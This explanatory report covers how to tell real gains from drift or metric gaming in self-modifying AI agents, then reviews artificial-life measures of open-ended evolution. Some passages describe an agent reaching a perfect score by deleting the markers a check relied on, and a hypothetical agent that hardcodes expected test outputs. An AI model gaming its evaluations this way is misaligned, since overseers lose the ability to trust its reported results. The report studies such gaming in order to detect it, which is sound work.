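# Measuring genuine open-ended improvement in self-modifying agent systems

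## Self-modifying agents and what counts as improvement

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that makes lasting changes to its own prompts, tools, code, memory, scoring rubrics or weights. It usually consists of a language model, which produces text and calls programs, and a harness, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model that let it work through a task over many steps. Developers hope that an agent that can modify itself will keep improving with little human effort, and many of them report rising scores. However, it is harder than it looks to tell whether a rising score means a more able agent.

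*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a pair made up of the model's weights and a harness, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent also has a working state, such as a half-finished plan or the text of the current exchange, which is separate from the pair and is discarded when the task ends. Under this definition, only durable changes to the weights or harness count as self-improvement. An agent that catches its own mistake and corrects the answer has not modified itself unless it also makes a durable change, such as adding a line to its prompt to check for that mistake next time.

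The idea predates language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it first proves the rewrite worthwhile. The machine starts with axioms covering its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards. A proof searcher then works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. When it finds a proof that switching now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the switch. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so a rewrite that passes is the best available one, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

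However, the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, including real ones. An agent built on a language model would have to ignore nearly all of them, because nobody can prove, for example, that a new search tool will help a given model fix bugs. Practical systems therefore test their changes, although a test can mislead in ways that a sound proof cannot.

### One loop, step by step

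*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a coding benchmark. The system starts from a single coding agent, a language model with fixed weights and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. This agent is the first entry in an archive of agent versions from which new ones descend.

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight s × h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1/(1 + n). An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to become the next parent.
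2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the patch the parent produced, the benchmark's private tests for that task and the test results. It returns one proposed improvement, written up like a request to a software engineer. The instructions ask for something of general use, with no fixes specific to the failed task.
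3. The parent carries out the request on its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The system scores the child on one of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, or Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Testing is staged to save money. On SWE-bench a child first tries 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and a further 140 if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.
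5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, however low its score. On SWE-bench only 51.3% of the children had that basic ability.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On both benchmarks, the system outperformed a control run in which the agent making the edits never changed. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. These results date from 2025 and used the models of that time, so they are now mainly of interest for how the agents improved. The edits in the best agent's lineage are the kind a human engineer might make. The agent gained the ability to view files by line range and to replace single strings, where before it had overwritten whole files. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick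 the best. Twice, at rounds 4 and 56, an agent in this lineage scored below its parent, so a rule that kept only agents that matched or beat their parents would have discarded an ancestor of the best agent.

Step 2 is somewhat suspect because it shows private tests to the model that proposes the edits, and that model could in principle write the answers into the agent's code. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

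### How far the edits can reach

The improver is the part of this loop that proposes changes, as distinct from the part that solves tasks. Here it is the diagnosing model together with the parent agent. The evaluator scores each version and so determines which changes the loop keeps. Here it is the benchmark's tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model's weights, the diagnosing step, the rule for choosing parents or the evaluator.

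Later systems have moved that boundary. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) edits its own weights. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, merges the task-solving part and the improver into one editable program, so the improver can rewrite itself. Over a run, it added a memory of past findings and a tracker that compares scores across generations. Some systems can also change how they are evaluated. In *SpecForge* (2026), a coding agent writes the tests that score its own specifications, without outside labels. Rubrics, the written criteria that a model applies when it acts as judge, can change too. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) evolves the rubric and harness together, and *SkillCoach* (2026) evolves rubrics for judging how well agents use stored skills, then compares them with key points that people marked.

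*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sorts the changes a self-modifying agent makes into four kinds. A task-local correction alters one answer. A persistent change alters something the agent keeps, such as its memory or tools. A structural change alters the improver, and a criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. Criterion changes matter most for measurement. Until one occurs, scores from different rounds are produced by the same evaluation. Afterwards, a higher score may come from a better agent or from the changed evaluation, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

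*Hyperagents* lets the improver change but keeps the evaluator and task data fixed. One stated reason is to prevent evaluation gaming. A fixed evaluator can still be gamed, though. In a side experiment reported in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that a check relied on.

Changing an evaluator can also be justified. *SEIS* (2026) concerns agents that rewrite inference engines, the software that runs a language model. The first check compared the probabilities that an engine gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. One early engine matched the original model on every question but did worse at writing solutions to school mathematics problems. The check ran only the code that reads a prompt, so it didn't test the agent's changes to the code that generates text. The researchers then added tasks that required generated answers.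 Scores would have stayed comparable under the old check, but broken engines would have continued to pass.

### Three explanations of a rising score

Suppose an agent's score climbs from 30 to 50 out of 100 over twenty rounds. At least three different histories could produce that rise, and a second measurement is needed to tell them apart.

The agent may have gained ability. Suppose it built itself a debugging tool and now solves tasks it used to fail. On 100 tasks of the same kind that were not used during the run, the first version might solve 30 and the last 48.

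The rise may be drift, meaning change that accumulates in the agent or its evaluator without improving the ability in question. Suppose the agent writes reports, and a model grades them with a rubric that the loop revises every round. If someone regrades the stored reports from round one with the rubric from round twenty, 50 pass, and if they grade the last reports with the first rubric, 30 pass. The rubric's wording has gradually loosened while the reports have not improved, and no part of the system exploited anything.

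Drift in the agent is harder to see. Edits can change which tasks it solves without making it better overall, and the loop then keeps whichever version scored higher by chance. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* guards against this by running the edited agent and its predecessor on the same tasks with the same random seeds, and by telling the agent that any difference within two standard errors is noise. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) recommends recording, for every edit, whether it repaired the failure that prompted it, how many of the predecessor's other failures it repaired, and how many correct answers it lost. Without the count of lost answers, an edit that repairs six tasks and breaks six others looks like progress even though the total hasn't changed.

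Or the agent may be gaming the metric, raising the score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 coding tasks and can read the tests. For 20 tasks it cannot solve, it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Its score rises to 50, but returns to 30 when the same tasks are tested with new inputs.

Real cases are seldom so easy to label. Chen and his co-authors cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on hidden answers did not change, and a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests although the robot never succeeded at the target task. In both studies, the loop's own signal diverged from actual performance. We can't determine from either result alone whether the checks had become more lenient or the system had found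 weaknesses in them. Both can also happen in a single run, along with some real improvement.

### Genuine improvement

In the rest of this report, genuine improvement means a gain in a quantity that the researchers fixed in advance and measure in a way the loop cannot influence. Fixing the quantity in advance stops them from checking many measures afterwards and reporting one that happened to rise. The loop can influence a test if the agent can see or edit it. The loop also influences any test it uses to choose among versions, even if the agent can neither see nor edit that test, because repeated selection favours versions that suit its particular tasks.

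The development signal is the score the loop uses to choose among changes. An audit is a measurement of the claimed improvement that played no part in that choice. Chen and colleagues ask that an audit be independent in two ways. Its tasks must be ones the loop never used for selection, and its grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the search. An audit that uses new tasks but the same model judge meets only the first condition. In their census, 60% of the 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving report an evaluation on tasks not used for selection.

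The Darwin Gödel Machine's headline 50.0% on SWE-bench is a development score, because the loop used the same tasks to rank its agents. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the loop used. The researchers then ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark, most of which the loop had never used, and got the 14.2% and 30.7% quoted above. The two starting scores are almost the same, so the smaller set was no easier for the original agent. The gain was 24 points on the smaller set and 16.5 on the full benchmark, so by this test most of the improvement is real, but nearly a third of the gain the loop recorded does not carry over.

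A gain that passes an audit may still not reflect the ability it is meant to measure. In one *Hyperagents* experiment, the agent had to predict whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper, and its accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0.0 to 0.71. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. A coin flip in the right format would score about 0.5. The gain satisfies the definition, since the researchers fixed the measure beforehand and kept the test papers out of the self-modification loop, but more than two thirds of it is no evidence of better judgement about papers.

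Open-endedness is the continuing production of new and meaningful things with no evident upper limit, though researchers disagree on the exact definition. For a self-modifying agent, this adds the requirement that gains continue and extend to new kinds of task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses the term for its search method, in which almost any agent in the archive can become a parent. Eighty rounds on one benchmark could hardly show that the resulting improvement is open-ended, because the set of tasks is fixed and the score cannot exceed 100%. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results come from fixed sets of tasks and "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

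Measuring genuine improvement requires naming a quantity in advance, but an open-ended system is supposed to produce things that nobody named in advance. A fixed test gives no credit for a new kind of ability, and a test written after the ability appears can be tailored to it. One partial solution is to fix the rule for drawing new tasks but leave the tasks themselves open. Another is to count what is new directly and check whether it lasts, as artificial life researchers, who study evolution in simulated worlds, were trying to do long before language models could edit code.

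## Evolutionary activity statistics

In an artificial life simulation, programs or creatures reproduce, mutate and compete. The population changes as long as mutation continues, so change alone is poor evidence that selection is producing anything useful. In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) asked how to tell whether a system is evolving. They followed innovations to see which ones last.

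Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations and spread useful ones, so a mutation that lasts much longer than luck would explain is probably useful. An observer can infer this without knowing what the mutation does or naming in advance the ability that ought to improve. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) turned this reasoning into the first quantitative test of open-ended evolution.

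### From components to three numbers

The researcher first chooses a component, the unit the statistics count. It can be anything that appears, passes to descendants and eventually disappears, such as a gene, a genotype (an organism's full set of genes) or, for fossils, a taxonomic family. For a self-modifying agent, it might be a tool or a code module.

Each component then gets a counter. In the simplest version, the counter goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists:

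Δᵢ(t) = 1 if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise

aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t) if component i exists at time t, and 0 otherwise

The value aᵢ(t) is the component's activity. As alternatives to counting presence, Bedau (1999), in *Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution*, mentions increasing the counter according to how common a component is or how much organisms use it. Counting presence requires only the dates when components appeared and disappeared, so it works for fossils as well as simulations.

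A high count alone isn't evidence that a component is useful, because all components tend to last a long time in a population where few creatures die. Researchers therefore estimate how long components would last by luck using a shadow run, a copy of the system in which chance replaces selection. Bedau and colleagues built one for Echo, a simulated world described below. Whenever a creature is born in Echo, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with its child mutating at Echo's rate, and whenever a creature dies in Echo, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. Shadow creatures don't eat, fight or meet each other. They have only a genotype and dates of birth, reproduction and death, so being well adapted can't help a genotype last.

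Three statistics summarise the counters. Diversity is the number of components present:

D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0

Cumulative activity per component, or mean activity, is the total of all the counters divided by diversity:

A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), and Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t)

New activity includes only the components that have recently lasted long enough to be taken seriously. These are the ones whose counters lie in a narrow band from a₀ to a₁:

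A_new(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), summed over components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁

To place the band, Bedau and colleagues plot how often each activity value occurs in the real run and in the shadow. Low values are more common in the shadow and high values in the real run, so the two curves cross at a value a′ that is equally likely to have come from either. The band extends on each side of a′ by 5% of the distance from a′ to the highest activity in either run. In one Echo run the curves crossed at 210,000 time steps, which gave a band from 170,000 to 250,000.

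Finally, the researcher subtracts the shadow's mean and new activity from the real run's, leaving the activity that chance does not explain. Bedau describes mean activity as a measure of the extent of adaptive evolution, meaning how much adaptive structure the system holds, and new activity as a measure of its intensity, meaning the rate at which new structure arrives. A system can have a lot of one and none of the other. For example, if a set of well-adapted components persists forever and no new ones enter, the extent grows while the intensity falls to zero.

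### A worked example

Suppose that a small system starts with components A and B and that C, D and E appear over the next few steps. B lasts two steps and D lasts only one. The table shows each component's counter, with a dash where the component is absent. The band for new activity runs from 4 to 5.

| Real run | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
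| B | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| C | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | – | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| E | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Diversity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The shadow run starts with the same two components. Random deaths remove both by step 4, and mutation creates four new components, V to Y.

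| Shadow run | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| B | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| V | – | – | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| W | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Y | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Diversity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

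At step 6 the real run has three components with counters of 6, 4 and 2. Diversity is 3, total activity is 12 and mean activity is 12/3 = 4. The shadow's mean is 6/3 = 2, so the normalised mean is 4 − 2 = 2. On average, the surviving components are two steps older than expected by chance.

The curves of the two runs meet at an activity of 3, which two counters reach in each run. With so little data, a band around 3 would include too much activity due to chance, so the example uses a stricter band that no shadow counter reaches. Component A is in the band at steps 4 and 5, and contributes 4/3 and then 5/3. By step 6 it is too old to count as new, but C has reached 4 and contributes 4/3.

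### Classes of long-term dynamics

The classification depends on whether each statistic stays at zero, levels off or keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues treat a statistic as unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero as time goes to infinity. An unbounded statistic must therefore grow at least in proportion to time, so one that grows like the square root of time counts as bounded. A statistic is positive if its long-run average stays above zero. Researchers can't establish either property from a finite run, so they judge the trend from a graph.

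Bedau and colleagues started with three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, merges the different versions of this classification into one table. It credits Skusa and Bedau's *Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2003) with adding a class in which old components persist but no new ones prove adaptive. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau had already presented such a class in a 1998 talk. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* divides the unbounded class into three. Class numbers differ between papers, and those below follow the merged table.

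| Class | Diversity | New activity | Activity per component | Dynamics | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | zero | zero | none | Bedau and colleagues |
| 2 | bounded | zero | unbounded | uncreative | Skusa and Bedau |
| 3 | bounded | positive | bounded | bounded | Bedau and colleagues |
| 4a | unbounded | positive | bounded | unbounded | Bedau and colleagues |
| 4b | bounded | positive | unbounded | unbounded | Channon |
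| 4c | unbounded | positive | unbounded | unbounded | Channon |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so it can grow without limit if components become more numerous, older, or both. A class 4 system must show this growth and keep producing new components that last. In 1998, Bedau and colleagues had seen unbounded total activity only where diversity grew. They mentioned growth through age in a footnote as something they had never observed.

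### Fossils, Echo, Tierra and Ecolab

The fossil data came from two compilations, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other of 3,358 families of marine animals. Because nobody can run a shadow of life on Earth, Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family in the fossil record was well adapted, since a badly adapted one would probably have died out without leaving a trace. From the Cambrian explosion onwards, diversity kept rising, new families kept appearing and mean activity stayed bounded, which puts the biosphere in class 4a.

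This result is less secure than it looks because more fossils are available from recent periods than from older ones, so recorded diversity tends to rise towards the present regardless of how evolution proceeds. Bedau and colleagues left this bias for later work. Standish notes that geography may also have contributed. If the number of species on a landmass grows as its area to the power 0.3, and few species cross the sea, then splitting one supercontinent into six equal parts multiplies the number of species by 6^(1 − 0.3), or about 3.5. By this rough estimate, the break-up of the continents explains a significant part of the growth in diversity since the Permian.

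John Holland designed Echo to show natural selection creating complex structures. Its agents carry strings of letters that determine whom they fight, trade with and mate with, and an agent copies itself once it has gathered enough resources. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the probability of interaction and a tax on the agents' resources. With almost no mutation, one genotype usually made up the whole population. Its counter rose by one at every step, but so did the counter in the shadow, so the difference was zero. Without the shadow, the raw figures would have shown activity growing forever even though nothing was changing. With mutation at nearly every birth, almost every child was a new genotype and none lasted. Echo was in class 1 at both extremes. At moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and a substantial tax, its new and mean activity were clearly higher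 than its shadow's. Diversity still levelled off, so Echo reached class 3 at best.

According to Standish, Bedau applied the statistics to Echo, several other artificial systems and Tierra, in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time, and none reached class 4. Carlo Maley's claim that two simple models had unbounded dynamics also did not hold up. Channon notes that one had less new activity than its shadow, that the other had lower mean activity than its shadow, and that Maley examined both only during their initial growth.

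Standish's own system, Ecolab, models an ecology with equations for how species affect one another's numbers, and mutation adds new species. Its shadow randomly redistributes the population changes at each step among the species. At very low mutation rates, Ecolab lost its unviable species and settled into a stable ecology whose members simply aged, which is class 2. At high rates, species came and went too fast to build up activity, which is class 1. (The paper's abstract swaps these two labels.) In between, successful newcomers roughly balanced extinctions, which is class 3.

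Standish also explained why Ecolab never reached class 4. Ecolab can hold more species only if a smaller share of the possible links between species exists. A new species inherits its parent's links and is as likely to gain one as to lose one, so this share does not fall over time and diversity cannot keep rising. Class 4 would require a rule that made links sparser, such as one that stopped mutants from competing with their parents.

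### Geb, the first artificial system to pass

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported the first artificial system in the unbounded class, Geb. Geb is a 20 × 20 grid of agents, each controlled by a small neural network that grows according to rules in the agent's genes. Agents can turn, move, mate with the agent in front of them or kill it. The program has no separate measure of fitness, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and its neighbours do.

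Channon counted the growth rules that agents actually used, recording them every 1,000 steps. The reported run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Geb can hold at most 400 agents with 20 neurons each, so the number of different rules in use had to level off, and class 4b was the only unbounded class it could reach. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow. In the last million steps, about 27% of real activity values lay above the band for new activity, while less than 3.5% of shadow values reached its lower edge. Of 20 runs, 17 gave this kind of result. In two of the others, the population nearly died out. In the third, a bad gene spread through the only surviving species and its members stopped reproducing.

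However, nobody can say what most of the later innovations in Geb do. Channon could describe the first successful species, whose agents spin on the spot while trying to kill and mate, and a rival that turned to face them. After that the networks became too complicated to interpret, and Channon calls the difficulty of identifying new behaviours a significant weakness of the system. The statistics can show that something is lasting longer than chance allows, but not whether it amounts to a new ability.

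Channon responded to the pass by looking for faults in the test. Two of the problems below, with their repairs, come from that work.

### The choice of component

Researchers must decide what to count before computing these statistics, and the decision affects the result. Channon rejected whole genotypes because Geb's genotypes contain many differences that have no effect on the agent. Counting complete growth rules caused a similar problem, since a mutation with no effect on the agent could end one component's count and start another's at zero. Channon then counted only the parts of each rule where a mutation usually matters. This choice is sensible, but Channon made it after trying an alternative, and another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently.

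A fixed list of components also misses the most interesting novelty, new kinds of unit. A researcher who counts only genes has no counter for a body made of many cells. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this in 1998 but replied that a large innovation at one level usually leaves traces at others. Counts of cell types, for example, would have jumped when multicellular life appeared, and Echo produced no such jump. This only partly solves the problem, because a jump in one count does not show what kind of thing caused it. At a 2015 workshop, David Ackley proposed finding components in the data instead, by looking for groups of elements that stay together in space and repeating the search at different scales (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, *Open-Ended Evolution*). This was a proposal for future research, and *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) still lists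 the need to specify entities in advance as a problem for detecting open-endedness statistically.

### Building a fair shadow

To build a shadow run, a researcher has to find every point where selection acts and replace selection with chance. Dolson and colleagues consider this difficult in many systems, and it is impossible for fossils. *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity* (Rechtsteiner and Bedau, 1999) offers a general-purpose model of evolution without selection as a common baseline. In their MODES metrics, Dolson and colleagues replace the shadow run with a persistence filter, which counts only lineages that survive for a set time.

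Even a well-built shadow population becomes less relevant as a run goes on. After millions of steps, Geb's real population consists of closely related working rules, and a mutation in one of them has a fair chance of producing another that works. The shadow population has scattered by then, so it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real population, which is the effect the subtraction is supposed to remove.

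Channon's repair is to reset the shadow after every record, so that it starts each 1,000-step interval as an exact copy of the real population. The subtraction then takes place separately for each component:

Δᵢᴺ(t) = Δᵢᴿ(t) − Δᵢˢ(t)

R stands for the real run, S for the shadow and N for the normalised result. A component gains a point if it survives the interval in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow. If it survives in both, its score stays the same, because it would have lasted under random selection.

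The method also provides a threshold for new activity. A component that makes no difference to survival is as likely to lose points as to gain them, so its score is equally likely to be above or below zero. The most negative score in a run therefore indicates how far chance can move the score of a useless component, and a score further than that above zero is better explained by usefulness. Across 20 new runs no score fell as low as −30, so Channon used a threshold of 30. Geb was again in class 4b, except in three runs that effectively died out and two that stagnated. The two sets of 20 runs took about three years of processor time on the computers of the time.

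### Components that never leave

A component is under stabilising selection when selection keeps it as it is. Its counter rises at every step, so one such component is enough to keep the mean rising indefinitely. Suppose component A in the worked example never dies, while new components keep replacing those in the other two places in the population. The counters might be 1,000, 4 and 2 at step 1,000, with a mean of about 335, and 2,000, 4 and 2 at step 2,000, with a mean of about 669. New components regularly reach the band from 4 to 5, so new activity is positive, and the system qualifies for class 4b even though two of its three places hold only short-lived components.

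Channon therefore proposed using the median, which is 4 at both times. With the original shadow, Geb's median activity grew in both the real run and the shadow, and the 2001 paper reported that the difference between them appeared bounded. Channon trusted neither this negative result nor the earlier positive one, because both relied on a shadow that had drifted. With the reset shadow, the normalised median kept growing.

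Using the median only raises the number of permanent components needed to make the test give a wrong result. If components that never die hold two of the three places in the example, the counters at step 1,000 might be 1,000, 998 and 4, so the median is 998 and still rising. Dolson and colleagues make the same point about real ecologies, where they expect most components to be under stabilising selection. The rest could behave like a class 3 system, and the whole would still be in class 4b.

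A system can keep evolving even when some of its components are long-lived. As Channon points out, humans share many genes with mice, flies and even plants, and life has continued to evolve while those genes persisted. But the counters cannot distinguish a component that later innovations depend on from one that has merely remained.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Channon cites experiments in which Stout and Spector tried and failed to get unlifelike systems into the unbounded class. A simple fitness function that kept requiring new components also made the old ones useless, so more innovation meant less persistence. Dolson and colleagues nevertheless think it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being open-ended in any sense researchers care about.

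### Novelty that does not accumulate

Human culture is often cumulative: people modify what earlier people made, and others modify the result. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022) distinguish cumulative culture from cultural change in which new traits do not build on old ones. They also distinguish "tall" traditions, which build up over time, from "wide" repertoires, which gain more traditions side by side. They treat whether change is bounded as a separate question from both distinctions.

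Evolutionary activity statistics cannot make these distinctions, because the formulas use only the times at which components exist. Suppose two agents each add one tool a week and keep all of them. In one agent, every new tool calls the previous one and does something that neither could do alone. In the other, the tools are unrelated scripts of about equal difficulty. Because the dates are identical, the two agents have the same diversity, mean activity and new activity, and if both keep going they end up in the same class. Channon's median and reset shadow don't help, because they use the same kind of record. To tell the agents apart, a researcher would also need to know which tools depend on which, and what each agent can do when the earlier tools are removed.

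## The MODES metrics and the simple systems that pass tests of open-endedness

MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) is a set of four metrics that Dolson and colleagues designed to extend the activity statistics. The metrics are change, novelty, complexity and ecology, and they don't require a shadow run. A population that never changes can't produce novelty, and without novelty neither complexity nor diversity can keep growing. Dolson and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for open-endedness, but perhaps not sufficient. They also wanted a metric for transitions in which several individuals combine into one, as cells once combined into bodies, but MODES did not yet include one.

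### The persistence filter

The persistence filter excludes variants that die out quickly, so that novelty counts do not simply reflect the mutation rate. At generation A, the researcher labels every organism, and offspring inherit the labels. At generation A + t, the researcher checks which labels remain. If a label has survived, the component that its first bearer had at generation A counts as persistent, even if the descendants have since changed. The metrics use only persistent components, so the researcher cannot compute the results for a generation until t generations later.

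A filter of a few generations removes only harmful mutants. Removing neutral ones, which make no difference to fitness, takes longer because they disappear only by chance. In an asexual population with nothing to preserve diversity, all living organisms will eventually descend from a single member of any earlier generation. Without selection, the median time for this to happen in a population of N is 2N generations, and it can take far longer. Selection shortens this time, so Dolson and colleagues mostly set the filter's length, t, equal to the population size. Some neutral lineages still get through. Dolson and colleagues regard this mainly as an advantage because drift can matter in evolution, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to count only useful novelty.

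### Complexity by removal of parts

To find out whether a site in a genome matters, the researcher removes it and measures fitness again. The site is informative if fitness falls, and probably is not if fitness stays the same or rises. In some systems, the researcher has to replace the site with an instruction that does nothing, because deleting it would shift the rest of the genome and change what other sites mean. The complexity of a genome is its number of informative sites. For example, a six-instruction program has a complexity of 4 if removing any one of four instructions lowers fitness and removing either of the other two does not.

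MODES can also discard uninformative sites before computing the other metrics, so two genomes that differ only in useless code count as one component. It identifies these sites by running an experiment on each genome, whereas Channon had to judge which parts of Geb's growth rules mattered.

Removing one site at a time can miscount informative sites when sites interact. If two instructions do the same job, removing either one has no effect, so neither counts as informative, even though losing both would be fatal. Dolson and colleagues warn that fragile genomes may therefore look more complex than robust ones. Testing pairs of sites is often feasible, but testing every combination is not.

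The removal test connects complexity with usefulness, but here "useful" means only that something raises fitness. If a coding agent's fitness is its test score, code that games the tests counts as informative, because removing it lowers the score.

### The four formulas

Let F be the set of components that pass the filter at the current timepoint, F′ the set that passed at the previous timepoint, and S the set that passed at any earlier timepoint.

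- Change = the number of components in F that are not in F′
- Novelty = the number of components in F that are not in S
- Complexity = the largest number of informative sites in any component in F
- Ecology = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summed over the components c in F, where P(c) is the share of the filtered population that has component c

Suppose A and B pass the filter at the first timepoint, A and C at the second, and B and C at the third. At the second timepoint, C is absent from both F′ and S, so change and novelty are both 1. At the third, B returns, so change is 1 again, but novelty is 0 because B is already in S. A population that cycles through a few old solutions can therefore have high change and no novelty.

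The ecology metric is Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of components and with how evenly they share the population. Two equally common components give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and two with shares of three quarters and one quarter give 0.81 bits.

MODES replaces mean activity with a change metric. A component that never leaves counts only once, when it arrives, so it can't keep raising the score as it could with the activity statistics. However, the filter removes less chance variation than a shadow run, and MODES cannot separate all of the activity classes. To decide whether complexity or diversity is still growing without limit, Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves and checking whether the best fit levels off, rather than judging a graph by eye.

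### Tests on NK landscapes and Avida

An NK landscape is an artificial fitness function for strings of N ones and zeros. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and the values of the next K bits, so a higher K makes the landscape more rugged. The baseline had 20 bits, K = 3, a population of 200 and a 5% chance of mutation per bit. The eight other treatments included a more rugged landscape (K = 10), longer genomes (N = 100), mutation rates of 0.5% and 10%, and populations of 20 and 1,000. Another treatment alternated the fitness function between two landscapes every 500 generations, and another, called fitness sharing, reduced the fitness of organisms that were too similar to others.

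Simple evolutionary algorithms usually stagnate, and the metrics detected this. At the end of the baseline runs, change was near zero and only one run was still producing novelty. Fitness sharing raised final change by 0.63 baseline standard deviations but did not raise novelty, presumably because populations were cycling through genomes they had already found. It was also the only treatment that reliably raised ecology. In most treatments, complexity rose to the length of the genome and stopped. An organism at that maximum is on a fitness peak, where changing any bit makes it worse, but the metric does not distinguish high peaks from low ones.

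Only the populations with the 10% mutation rate were still reliably producing novelty at the end, and Dolson and colleagues attribute this to drift. With so many mutations, some new lineages lasted long enough to pass the filter without being any better. Ranking by novelty alone would put these populations first, even though the high mutation rate lowered complexity by 2.6 standard deviations because organisms had trouble staying on a peak.

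The other test system, Avida, is a simulated world of programs that copy themselves. Each new copy overwrites the program in another cell, so programs that copy themselves quickly have an advantage. In the empty environment, only efficient copying matters. In the Logic 9 environment, programs can also earn processor time by computing logic functions of one or two inputs. Dolson and colleagues ran each environment 30 times at each population size (500, 1,000 and 2,000).

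Complexity differed clearly between the two environments. In the empty one it rose quickly, then fell as programs became more efficient, and levelled off. In Logic 9 it was still rising when the runs ended, because programs need more code to make good use of the tasks. Novelty slowly declined in Avida. Its curve almost matched the curve for change, so programs seldom returned to earlier genomes.

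These results match what researchers already knew about both systems, which is good evidence that the metrics measure what they are meant to. Nobody has built a fully open-ended artificial system, so we don't know how the metrics would behave in one. Dolson and colleagues suggest applying MODES to a laboratory experiment in which 12 populations of *E. coli* have evolved for more than 60,000 generations, though complexity would be harder to measure there.

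### Chromaria

Soros had already used an early version of the framework to test ideas about what causes open-endedness. Chromaria is an artificial world of coloured circles, each controlled by a small network. A circle must find a region that matches its colours before it can reproduce. It then plants itself there, changing the colours that later circles encounter.

Dolson and colleagues describe three conditions that Soros tested. Organisms must meet some minimal criterion before they reproduce, new kinds of organism must create new ways to meet it, and individuals must control how they interact with the world. Soros compared Chromaria with versions that lacked these conditions and found strong evidence that change and novelty need all three. Other systems may work differently. But this is a good use of the metrics, because the same measurement only has to be sensitive to the missing condition,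 and no score has to define open-endedness.

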